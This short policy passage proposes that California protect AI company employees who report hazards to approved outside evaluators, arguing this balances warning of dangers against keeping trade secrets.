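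Outside evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic already see confidential material under contract, so telling them about a hazard carries less risk than telling a journalist. California could extend whistleblower protection to employees who report to approved evaluators, provided the evaluators keep trade secrets confidential and report serious dangers to the attorney general. Employees could then warn the outsiders best able to understand the danger, and the company would keep most of its control over who learns its secrets.
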